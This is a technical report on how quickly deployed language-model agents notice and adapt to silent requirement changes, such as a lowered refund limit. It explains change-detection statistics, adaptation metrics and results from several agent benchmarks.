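# How quickly deployed language-model agents adapt to changing requirements without human correction

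## What adaptation without human correction means and how its speed is measured

A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps. It calls tools such as a database, a web browser or a payment interface, receives the results as text, and uses them to choose its next step. Firms increasingly keep one agent working on the same code repository or database for a long time, according to *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026). *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) lists changes that occur over such periods, such as new interface versions, withdrawn functions, altered data formats, and safety requirements that shift with regulation and company rules. All of these change the agent's requirements, meaning whatever it must do or respect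 for its work to count as correct. The question is how many attempts an agent needs to work correctly again after such a change when no person tells it that it has gone wrong.

### What can change after release

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a function from a context $c$ to an output $y$. The context is the text the model reads before it acts: its instructions, the task history and any stored notes. The weights, usually written $\theta$, are the numerical parameters, set by training, that determine how the model turns a context into an output. An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the software that runs the tools, stores the notes, and controls what the model sees and when to retry or stop.

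Ordinary use does not change a model's weights $\theta$, so the same context always yields the same range of likely outputs. As Mirtaheri and colleagues set out, experience can therefore affect the model's later behaviour only by adding something new to the context $c$ or through further training that alters $\theta$. Researchers call it in-context learning when the model does better because it reads past experience in its context. The improvement lasts only while that text remains there, so a deployed model loses all its accumulated experience when the context resets, as *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) notes, unless the harness has saved some of it. The harness can also change. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) examines agents that rework their own harness after seeing how tasks turned out, with the weights frozen throughout.

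### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent pay refunds through an interface that answers each request with "accepted" or "rejected" and gives no reason. The interface pays refunds of up to 200 euros immediately, but larger ones have to go by bank transfer, which takes a week. It accepts 90% of requests within this limit, and the rest fail for reasons unrelated to the limit, such as an expired card.

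The shop then lowers the limit to 100 euros without notice. If the agent carries on as before, the interface accepts only 50% of the same stream of requests. The change affects refunds between 100 and 200 euros, which make up a share $f$ of requests. Solving $0.9(1-f)=0.5$ gives an $f$ of about 0.44. An agent that has worked out the new limit and sends these refunds by bank transfer returns to 90%, provided that transfers fail no more often than instant payments.

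### Kinds of change

The changes an agent may face differ in whether anyone announced them and in whether the rule itself changed or only the cases it applies to.

| | The rule changes | The rule stays and the cases change |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | A supplier writes in its release notes that its booking interface will soon require a passport number. | A manager tells the support desk that it will also serve customers in Spain, on the existing terms. |
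| **Silent** | A shop lowers its refund limit and tells nobody. | After Christmas, refund requests shift towards expensive gifts, under the same limit. |

Statisticians who study changing data, which they call concept drift, distinguish two kinds of change. Let $X$ be the case and $y$ the right answer to it. Real drift is a change in $p(y \mid X)$, the link between case and answer, while virtual drift is a change in $p(X)$, the mix of cases. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) adds that detecting real drift typically requires labelled data. The refund agent's new limit is an example of real drift. Incoming requests look the same as before, so the agent can learn about the limit only from acceptances and rejections.

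Changing the cases an agent faces can also slow its learning, even when the underlying rule stays the same. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In half of them, the characters, objects or layouts change from one episode to the next while the rule stays fixed. Agents could learn more slowly in these games, and the slowdown tended to be larger for weaker models.

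Some changes fall between announced and silent. In a card-sorting experiment in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), participants knew that the matching rule could change but not when or how. A subject with that warning is already watching for a change, so it probably adapts faster than an agent without the warning would. Changes also differ in pace. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) separates abrupt drift from gradual drift, in which old and new conditions mix for a while, and notes that old conditions often return, for instance with the seasons. The drop in the refund limit is abrupt. If the shop raises the limit again every January, an agent that has deleted the old value from its notes has to learn it again.

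How much of the difficulty comes from the silence? Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested this with agents that work through a computer's command line. They took tasks that a capable model could solve, changed one thing in the environment on which the solution relied (making a folder read-only, for example), and checked that the task remained solvable. Each agent then faced the original task, the changed task, and the changed task with a sentence disclosing the change but no advice on handling it. With $P$ for the success rate at the first attempt, their measures are

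$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}.$$

The adaptation gap $\Delta_{\text{adapt}}$ is the drop in success rate caused by a change, and the disclosure gain $\Delta_{\text{disc}}$ is the amount recovered when the agent is told about the change. On one of three task sets, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Disclosure recovered a substantial fraction of the loss across models, so much of the loss comes from difficulty finding out what has changed, and the rest from difficulty coping with it.

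Some silent changes leave no trace that the agent could detect. Suppose the shop's policy now forbids refunds above 100 euros, but nobody updates the interface, which still accepts them up to 200. The acceptance rate stays at 90%, and any request the agent could send would get the same answer as before. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) calls the old and new rules in such a case indistinguishable to the agent.

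### What counts as human correction

Human correction means that a person tells the agent, during use, that it was wrong or what to do instead. Environment feedback is any signal that reaches the agent without such a person, such as error messages, rejections, test results and scores. People wrote the tests and error messages, but they wrote them beforehand for any program, without seeing this agent's work, so these signals count as environment feedback. A customer who complains in the chat about a wrong amount is correcting the agent, so any improvement that follows falls outside the subject of this report. Announcements are a third category, because a supplier who publishes release notes is not responding to anything the agent did.

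Experimenters use roughly the same definition. Singh and colleagues require the agent to both discover the change and recover from it without human guidance. Mirtaheri and colleagues let agents learn only from their own attempts and the environment's feedback, and exclude demonstrations and teaching by a stronger model. Excluding a teacher model is stricter than the definition here, which allows a language model to serve as an automatic grader.

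### Noticing, inferring, discarding, retaining

After a silent change, the refund agent has to notice that rejections have become more frequent and infer that the limit is now 100 euros, rather than that the payment service is failing at random. It has to discard the note in its files that sums up to 200 euros go through, but retain what is still true, such as how to look up an order and which sums need a bank transfer.

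This four-part division is specific to this report, and published work divides adaptation differently. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research that splits it into detection, diagnosis and behavioural update, without a separate part for what the agent should keep. Researchers in continual learning, the study of how systems learn new tasks without losing old ones, use the terms plasticity and stability. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* measures both, and counts forgetting on earlier groups of tasks and interference with later groups as damage to stability. Plasticity roughly covers inferring and discarding, and stability covers retaining, but neither term singles out noticing.

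The four are kept apart because agents can succeed at one and fail at another. Singh and colleagues found that agents often encountered evidence of the change but did not diagnose its cause. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, had models make decisions under a hidden rule that changed without notice, and scored both the decisions and the models' accounts of what had changed. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6-Luna did about equally well on decisions (37.7 and 35.1, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100), but scored 25.9% and 10.0% on identifying the change. Identifying what changed requires both noticing a change and inferring what it was, so the second score does not separate the two, but decision scores alone would have hidden the difference between the models.

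A high completion rate can also hide an agent's failure to discard tools that no longer work. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several groups of interchangeable tools and changed which group worked without telling them. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of its turns, but only a quarter of its tool calls went to the working group because it called the others as well. Even where the working group had not changed, it received only about half of the calls, so some of this behavior is a general habit of trying everything.

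### Counting the trials and the losses

Detection delay measures only how long an agent takes to notice a change. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) defines it as $t_{\text{detection}} - t_{\text{drift}}$, the time between the change and the system's signal that it has occurred. Here the unit is trials, so an agent that first treats the limit as suspect on the eighth request after the change has a delay of eight.

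Trials to recovery is the number of trials from the change until performance first meets a chosen standard. If the change comes at trial $\tau$ and performance first meets the standard at trial $t'$, the measure is $t' - \tau$. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a subject matches cards by colour, shape or number and the rule changes without notice once the subject has mastered it. Mastery means five correct matches in a row, and the score depends on the number of guesses needed to get there. A streak works as the standard there because a correct match is always marked correct. Feedback from the refund interface is noisier. An agent that has learned nothing and has half its requests accepted still has about a one in four chance of getting five acceptances in a row somewhere in its first twenty requests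 after the change. For feedback of this kind, an average over a longer window is a safer standard than a streak.

Two agents can recover equally fast and do very different damage on the way. Cumulative regret captures this. Write $\mu_t(a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ at trial $t$, $a_t$ for the action taken and $a_t^{\star}$ for the best one available at that moment. Over $T$ trials,

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( \mu_t(a_t^{\star}) - \mu_t(a_t) \bigr).$$

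*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) calls the quantity dynamic regret because the best action may change between trials. The refund agent that doesn't change its behavior loses $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ of an accepted refund per request. If it recovers after 20 requests, its regret is 8. Another agent might also need 20 requests but probe the limit so poorly that only 20% of its refunds are accepted in the meantime, which makes its regret $20 \times 0.7 = 14$. Computing regret requires knowing the best action, which an experimenter usually knows but a deployed agent does not.

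Adaptation speed can also be measured by time instead of by number of trials. *EdgeBench* (2026) measures learning speed as the performance gained in two hours, which suits tasks where an agent may submit as many attempts as it likes. An agent that makes many quick, wasteful attempts looks better when measured by the hour than by the trial.

### First a test, then a lesson

An agent that learns on the job has no separate test, so it is usually evaluated by score-then-update, also called prequential or test-then-train evaluation, which Mirtaheri and colleagues trace to work by Dawid in 1984. The agent attempts a task, the experimenter records the score, and only then may the experience enter the agent's notes or weights before the next task. Each score therefore reflects what the agent learned from earlier tasks. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' version, the agent makes 16 parallel attempts at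 each new task from the same context and weights, and only these attempts count toward the score. Any further rounds on that task serve as practice.

Haug and colleagues (2022) note in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* that this method gives a more pessimistic figure than periodic tests on held-out data, because the poor early results stay in the total. Those results should count when measuring a deployed agent, because its early errors affect customers, for example by leaving them without refunds they were due.

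A running average can hide a recent drop in performance. If the refund agent scores 90% on 1,000 requests and then 50% on the next 20, its running average is still 89.2%. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes this problem and the standard remedies, which are to average over a sliding window of recent trials or to give older trials progressively less weight. With a window of 20 requests, the refund agent's score would be 50%. The survey uses the word "prequential" only for averages computed in these two ways.

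### Why a high score does not prove learning

The scores below are invented. Each agent works through five tasks while keeping its experience, then repeats them with its experience cleared before each one. Agent C's tasks are different from the other agents' and happen to get easier.

| Agent | Scores with experience | Scores with a fresh start | Mean | Slope | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
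| A | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 60 | 5 | 0 |

A has the best scores because it was good from the start, and it learned nothing. Only B learned, even though it has the worst mean score.

The slope column shows Li and colleagues' learning slope, which is the coefficient $\beta_1$ in a straight line $y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \epsilon_t$ fitted to the scores $y_t over episodes $t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the scatter around the line. In their games, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean score, 61.0 against 51.1 for Qwen 3.8 Max, but Qwen improved faster, by 6.3 points per episode against 5.2. The slope distinguishes A from B, but it is misleading for C, whose scores rise only because the work gets easier. It is also misleading when the line is fitted across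 a rule change, because a fall and a recovery can cancel out. To measure adaptation, the fit should therefore start at the change.

Gain deals with C. For task $t$ it is

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{experienced}} - r_t^{\text{fresh}},$$

the agent's score with its accumulated experience minus the score of the same agent started fresh on the same task, a measure that Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) use in *Continual Learning Bench*. Whatever makes a task easy or hard enters both terms and drops out. (Li and colleagues use "learning gain" for something else, the average of the last few episodes minus that of the first few.) Mirtaheri and colleagues report a gain of this kind for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B: its mean success over four environments was 28.8% without memory and 49.4% with the best way of replaying past attempts in its context. The price of the measure is a second set of runs, under conditions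 that the experimenter can reset.

Gain can also be negative, which *AgentStream* (2026) interprets as a sign that accumulated experience is interfering. A silent change is a likely cause. Just after the limit drops, the refund agent relies on its note about 200 euros and gets 50% of its requests accepted. A fresh agent with no notes might cautiously send everything above 50 euros by bank transfer. Its customers would wait longer, but 90% of its requests would be accepted, so the experienced agent's gain in acceptance rate would be minus 40 percentage points.

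## Noticing that a requirement has changed

After the shop lowers its refund limit, the agent sees more rejections. A few extra rejections are weak evidence of a change, because one request in ten already failed. An agent that treats every rejection as a new rule will keep abandoning methods that still work, but one that waits for overwhelming evidence will keep sending requests that the shop is certain to reject. Factory engineers faced the same problem when deciding whether a few bad parts were due to chance or a faulty machine. The statistics that grew out of their work give a lower limit on the average delay of any detector, and language-model agents often miss changes that are easy to detect by this standard.

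### The CUSUM detector

Walter Shewhart's early control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. In 1954 E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, so that many small signs together could raise the alarm. Statisticians call his method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It needs two numbers in advance: the acceptance rate before the change and the rate to watch for afterwards. For the refund agent these are 90% and 50%. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe the procedure, which the agent would repeat for each result $x_t$:

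1. Score the result by how much likelier it is after the change than before, $\ell_t = \ln \dfrac{P_{\text{after}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{before}}(x_t)}$. A rejection is five times as likely after the change (50% against 10%), so it scores $\ln 5 = 1.61$. An acceptance scores $\ln(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$.
2. Add the score to a running sum, but never let the sum drop below zero: $W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell_t)$, with $W_0 = 0$.
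3. Raise the alarm as soon as $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

Before the change, the scores average −0.37 per request, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards they average 0.51, and the sum climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long run of acceptances would make the sum very negative, and later rejections would have to offset that before they could trigger a detection.

The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. Let $G$ be the mean number of trials between false alarms while nothing has changed. A threshold of $h = \ln G$ keeps that mean at $G$ or above, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) shows. For $G = 1{,}000$ the threshold is 6.91. One possible run of requests after the limit drops looks like this:

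| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Sum | 0 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 2.04 | 3.65 | 3.06 | 4.67 | 6.28 | 5.70 | 7.31 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at the eleventh request. It needs to store only one number between requests, so a harness could run it in a few lines of code without involving the model.

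### The shortest possible delay

To raise the alarm, the sum has to climb to $\ln G$. Its average step after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D(\text{after}\,\|\,\text{before}) = \sum_x P_{\text{after}}(x)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{after}}(x)}{P_{\text{before}}(x)}.$$

$D$ measures how much evidence of a change each result provides, on average, after the change has happened. It is zero if the distribution of results stays the same. It also depends on the direction of the change. $D$ is 0.51 when acceptance falls from 90% to 50% but 0.37 when it rises from 50% to 90%, so the improvement takes longer to detect than the equally large decline.

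Dividing the height of the climb by the average step gives

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln G}{D(\text{after}\,\|\,\text{before})}.$$

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that CUSUM reaches this delay as $G$ grows very large, and that no detector with the same $G$ can beat it in that limit. He measured delay cautiously, as the average delay when the change comes at the worst moment and after the least helpful earlier results. For CUSUM, this worst case occurs when the sum is at zero as the change comes. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is the best detector by this measure for every $G$.

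For the refund agent with $G = 1{,}000$, the formula gives the following delays. The last column assumes that the agent carries on as before until the alarm.

| Acceptance falls from 90% to | $D$ | Requests until detection | Accepted refunds lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.511 | 14 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 156 | 16 |
| 85% | 0.012 | 565 | 28 |

Halving a small drop almost quadruples the detection delay. Small changes therefore do more total damage before detection than large ones, even though they do less damage per request. Making false alarms rarer by raising $G$ tenfold, to 10,000, lengthens each delay by only a third, to 18 requests for the largest drop and 207 for the fall to 80%.

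Lorden's result is asymptotic, so the ratio of the formula to the true delay approaches 1 only as $G$ grows without bound. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes that the exact delay generally has no closed formula. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* shows that the relative error shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln G$, so $G$ would have to rise from a thousand to a million to halve it. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared a formula of this kind with simulations of a related detector. The formula overstated the delay by 49% when the chance of a false alarm was 12%, and by 9% when the chance was about six in a million. The estimates of 14 and 156 requests give the approximate size of the delay, but the first could be off by a few requests and the second by a few dozen.

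### What the agent knows beforehand

The calculation also assumes that the agent knows both acceptance rates. It can estimate the old rate from its records, but it has to guess the new one. A detector tuned for a fall to 80% still catches a fall to 50%, but takes about 24 requests instead of 14. The opposite mistake is worse. If the detector is tuned for a fall to 50% and acceptance falls only to 80%, its scores still average −0.15 per request, so it will hardly ever raise the alarm in reasonable time. Tuning for the smallest change worth catching is therefore safer. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) shows how to design a single CUSUM test for a whole range of possible rates, though this test should generally be slower than one designed for the correct rates.

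Knowing how often rules change helps too. Suppose a change comes with a fixed probability $\rho$ at each trial, and the agent accepts a probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm. The delay of the best detector is then roughly

$$\frac{|\ln \alpha|}{|\ln(1-\rho)| + D},$$

a result that Veeravalli and Banerjee derive for small $\alpha$. With $\rho = 0.01$, the extra term in the denominator is 0.01. This shortens the delay for a fall from 90% to 80% by almost a fifth and for a fall to 50% by only 2%. An agent with a warning that rules may change should therefore benefit most when the change is hard to see.

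The agent can save far more time by tracking the affected requests separately. Only refunds between 100 and 200 euros are affected, and their acceptance rate falls from 90% to zero. If the agent keeps a separate sum for these refunds, each rejection adds $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$, each acceptance resets the sum, and three rejections in a row reach the threshold. These refunds make up 44% of requests, so three arrive within about seven requests, half the delay of an agent that watches only the overall rate. If the requirement hadn't changed, three rejections in a row would occur about once in 1,110 refunds of this size. However, the agent doesn't know in advance which range matters, and if it divides requests into too many ranges, each one gathers data slowly.

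### Changes that only exploration reveals

All of this assumes that the change affects results the agent sees. Suppose the agent has adapted to the limit of 100 euros and sends refunds between 100 and 200 euros by bank transfer. The shop then raises the limit back to 200. The transfers still go through and instant payments below 100 euros still succeed 90% of the time, so the agent's results look the same as before. $D$ is zero, and the delay is therefore infinite. Customers wait a week for money they could have had at once, and no analysis of the agent's records will reveal this.

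The agent can find out only by occasionally trying an instant payment above 100 euros. Suppose it does so for 5% of the refunds in that range. Once the limit is back at 200 euros, each request has a probability of $0.05 \times 0.44 \times 0.9 = 0.02$ of revealing the change, so the agent finds out after 50 requests on average. One acceptance is enough, because there would be none under the lower limit. While the limit remains at 100 euros, however, every such attempt fails, and the agent loses about one accepted refund per 50 requests. Testing a tenth as often would cut that loss to a tenth but lengthen the average wait to 500 requests.

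When an option the agent already uses stops working, as in the original refund change, the agent gets evidence that a requirement has changed without having to explore. It may still have to explore to find a replacement.

### Tools that silently stop working

The revised version of Ye's set-shifting test puts agents in this position. The agents schedule meetings over 90 turns, with three groups of five interchangeable tools for finding a free slot. Only one group works at a time. Calls to the others fail without explanation, and the tool descriptions never change. Group A works for the first 15 turns, then group B works until turn 40. The run then splits into three branches that start from the same saved state. In the first, group A works again; in the second, group C works for the first time; and in the third, the control, group B keeps working. Each branch splits in the same way at turn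 65. Ye ran the test 16 times for each of four models.

Unlike the refund interface, the working group never fails here, so an agent that knew this could conclude from one failed call that something had changed.

Ye measures routing accuracy and completion separately. Routing accuracy is the share of an agent's tool calls that go to the working group after each shift, multiplied across shifts. Completion is the percentage of turns in which the agent gets the job done, even if it calls failing groups along the way. The table shows both for the turns after turn 40, in the control branch and in the branch where C starts to work. Routing accuracy also includes the earlier shift from A to B.

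| Model | Routing accuracy, B continues | Routing accuracy, shift to C | Completion, B continues | Completion, shift to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.82 | 0.38 | 94% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.15 | 80% | 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 100% | 60% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro adapts best to the shift by routing accuracy, but GPT-5.5 does best by completion because it tends to call several groups at once. An agent that ignored all feedback and called one tool from every group each turn would complete every turn with a routing accuracy of $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = 0.11$, close to GPT-5.5's 0.14. GPT-5.5's high completion rate is therefore weak evidence that it noticed the shift. Calling several groups at once is also safe only when the calls just look things up. A refund agent that sent every refund both as an instant payment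 and by bank transfer would pay many customers twice.

Other models failed in different ways. In one DeepSeek run, the agent chose group A at the start and kept using it through both shifts. Its reasoning at turn 41 includes the words "All failed", but it then took a time slot from a supporting tool and drafted the email. It did the same for the next 24 turns. In a MiMo run, the agent raised its calls from three to eight when group C took over, all of them to A and B, and then nearly returned to its old pattern. Both agents saw the failures but did not conclude that another group might now work.

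Ye also checked whether the agents had settled on B before it stopped working, since only then does a return to B show that an agent is repeating an old routine. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. In those runs, when they missed the working group after the shift to C, they almost always went back to B. MiMo and GPT-5.5 had settled on B in only two runs each. MiMo's low completion therefore has more to do with failing to find a dependable routine than with keeping an old one.

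In a smaller experiment, replacing the bare failure message with one saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable did not improve routing accuracy much. GPT-5.5 scored 0.05 with the clearer message and 0.06 with the bare one, and DeepSeek's accuracy also hardly changed. With only four or five runs per model, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

### Ability and default behaviour

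Would the agents do better if someone told them how to react? Ye added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, to switch to a different group the moment it failed, and to avoid mixing groups. Averaged over the branches, with eight runs per model, this had the following effect:

| Model | Routing accuracy, default prompt | Routing accuracy, added instruction | Turns that missed the working group after a shift to C |
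|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |

The weights and tools were the same as before, so GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro must already have been able to follow the changes but didn't do so by default. In one DeepSeek run with the instruction, the agent tried B, then A, then C within turn 41, and used only C afterwards. The default behavior also depends on how the tools are described. In a separate experiment with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when they were described as parts of one service, but about one when they were described as rival providers.

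The jump from 0.14 to 0.86 overstates the improvement in noticing. The prompt included an instruction not to mix groups, which alone would raise GPT-5.5's routing accuracy considerably. The last column is better evidence because calling extra groups doesn't lower an agent's score there. The prompt also gave the agents a complete strategy as well as a warning that tools might fail, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would have found a strategy themselves.

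The instruction hardly helped the two weaker models. They may have been unable to apply it over a long session, or it may have needed stronger wording. Ye suggests that training is more likely to help. The sample has only four models, so it offers at most weak evidence of a link between general capability and response to the prompt.

This instruction also would not suit every agent. Switching at the first failure is right when working tools never fail, but it would give the refund agent a false alarm every ten requests on average ($G = 10$ in Lorden's terms). Operators who want to use such a prompt need to know how noisy the feedback is, and an agent that gets both reliable and noisy feedback has to work out for itself which kind it is getting.

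### When some failures are chance

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested models with noisy feedback. On each of 250 trials, the model chose between two planets and won or lost 100 coins. The planets' chances of a win were 80% and 20%, 50% each, or 20% and 80%. These chances changed once the model had picked the target planet in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials if it had not. The fixed schedule went through the three states in order, while the random schedule chose the next state at random from the other two. Models were told in the prompt that the better planet might change several times, but not when. Each model completed 200 runs per schedule.

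Where the table gives two figures, the fixed schedule comes first. Regret is in coins and covers up to 20 trials after each change.

| | Switched after a loss | Trials spent on the old choice | Regret | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% / 4% | 19.6 / 27.4 | 812 / 460 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% / 21% | 7.2 / 10.1 | 403 / 317 | 126 / 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% / 21% | 7.3 / 10.9 | 459 / 369 | 120 / 131 |
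| Humans | 50% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

Choosing at random would win 125 times on average, since the two planets' chances of winning add up to 100% in every state. On the fixed schedule, DeepSeek-V3.2 did far worse than that, GPT-5.2 slightly worse, and Gemini about the same. Persistence is especially harmful in this design, because the rates change soon after the model has found the better planet.

All three models nearly always stayed with a choice that had just won, but after a loss they switched much less often than people did. Wang, Ward and Zhang argue that the models are bad at judging whether a loss is bad luck or a sign of change. Lorden's formula gives a delay of about eight trials for a detector with $G = 1{,}000$ when a choice drops directly from 80% to 20%, so seven trials on the old choice would be respectable if changes were rare. Here the rates never stayed the same for more than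 16 trials, and an agent that had learned this from its history should have accepted more false alarms to detect changes faster.

To explain the persistence, the researchers fitted a learning model to the choices. The model keeps an estimated value for each planet and moves it towards each new outcome by a fraction, the learning rate, which may differ for wins and losses. In the simpler version of the model, on the fixed schedule, DeepSeek-V3.2's learning rate was 0.42 for wins and only 0.03 for losses, so it learned little from losses. Gemini's rates were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26, but it very consistently chose the planet with the higher estimated value, even when the difference was small, and so explored the other planet too little. This diagnosis is tentative because the fitted values depend on the choice of learning model and changed considerably when the researchers added another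 parameter.

Under the random schedule, the models stuck with old choices longer than under the fixed one, yet lost less and won more. Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that unpredictability makes the models more rigid, but part of the effect may come from the design. In the fixed schedule, the better planet is always the opposite of the last one. In the random schedule, the rates go from 80/20 to 50/50 and back to the same 80/20 in about a quarter of cases. Sticking with the old choice is then correct, but under the published definition it still adds to the number of trials spent on that choice.

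The study also did not test the humans on both schedules, and the models had to answer with a single letter, which ruled out written reasoning in the reply. The results are therefore better evidence of how these models react to losses by default than of what an agent that could reason in writing first would do.

### When the customer announces the change

Agents handle a change much more easily when someone tells them about it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 banking, retail and airline tasks in which a simulated customer switches goals mid-conversation, often announcing the switch. For example, the customer might ask to unlock a card and then to dispute a charge.

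Goal-shift recovery time counts the turns from the announcement of a new goal to the agent's acknowledgement of it, to its first relevant tool call, and to completion. If the customer changes the goal at turn 10, and the agent acknowledges the change at turn 12, makes its first relevant tool call at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. This separates noticing a change from acting on it. Because these times are counted in conversation turns, they are not comparable with the 14 requests that the refund agent needs.

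A shift counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't pass the customer to a human. In banking, GPT-4o recovered from 79.3% of shifts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 58.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 57.7%. Transfers to a human accounted for nearly all the remaining shifts (20.7%, 40.1% and 41.5% respectively), and each model missed less than 2% of shifts without a transfer. Even these models, which are several generations old, rarely overlooked a change that the customer had stated.

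The most striking contrast in the paper is unreliable. The paper reports 92.2% recovery for GPT-4o and 48.6% for Gemini on new airline tasks, but Rana and colleagues state in an appendix that they lacked the credits to assess Gemini's recovery on those tasks. Acknowledging a change is also little guarantee of handling the task well, since GPT-4o's overall score on the same tasks for communication, correct actions and compliance with instructions was 59.5%.

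## Working out the new rule from trial and error

Once the refund agent suspects that the limit has changed, it has to find the new one from an interface that returns only "accepted" or "rejected". Information theory sets a minimum number of requests for this, much as Lorden's result sets a minimum detection delay. The minimum depends on how many limits the agent considers possible, how often the replies are misleading, and what the agent expected beforehand.

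### Six requests for 64 limits

Suppose the new limit could be any multiple of 5 euros from 5 to 320, and that the agent considers all 64 possibilities equally likely. Suppose also, for now, that every reply is correct. After $n$ requests, the agent has seen one of at most $2^n$ sequences of acceptances and rejections, and each sequence can correspond to only one inferred limit. To identify the limit, the agent therefore needs $2^n \ge 64$, or at least 6 requests. In information theory terms, a yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, and identifying one of 64 equally likely limits takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits.

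The agent can reach this minimum by bisection, which means testing the middle of the remaining range each time. If the true limit is 100 euros, the search goes as follows:

| Request | Amount (euros) | Reply | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | rejected | 5 to 160 (32 limits) |
| 2 | 85 | accepted | 85 to 160 (16) |
| 3 | 125 | rejected | 85 to 120 (8) |
| 4 | 105 | rejected | 85 to 100 (4) |
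| 5 | 95 | accepted | 95 or 100 (2) |
| 6 | 100 | accepted | 100 (1) |

An agent that started at the old limit of 200 euros and went down in steps of 5 would need 21 requests, and the shop would reject 20 of them. The shop's replies carry little information because the agent can predict most of them. Once it knows that the limit is below 200, it can be 97% sure that a request for 195 will fail, so the reply provides only about 0.17 bits of information. If the rejection message stated the limit, the agent would know it after one rejection.

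Bisection works only if the limit doesn't change during the search and is on the agent's list of candidates. The agent must also be able to choose which amounts to try, which is unrealistic here because the amounts come from customers. Suppose each customer's refund is equally likely to be any of the 64 amounts, and the agent tries each one as an instant payment. To be certain of the limit, it has to see a refund of 100 euros accepted and one of 105 rejected, which takes 96 requests on average. But after only 20 requests, the gap between the largest accepted refund and the smallest rejected one already averages about 30 euros.

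### When some replies are wrong

If 10% of replies are wrong at random, the six-step search finds the right limit only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of the time, because a single wrong reply removes the true limit from the list and the search never returns to it.

Each reply is also worth less, because part of its information describes the random error instead of the limit. For an error rate $q$, that part is

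$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

which comes to 0.47 bits for $q = 0.1$. At most 0.53 bits remain. Six bits divided by 0.53 is 11.3, so an agent that wants to be nearly certain needs at least 12 requests. Accepting a 5% risk of naming the wrong limit lowers the minimum only to 11.

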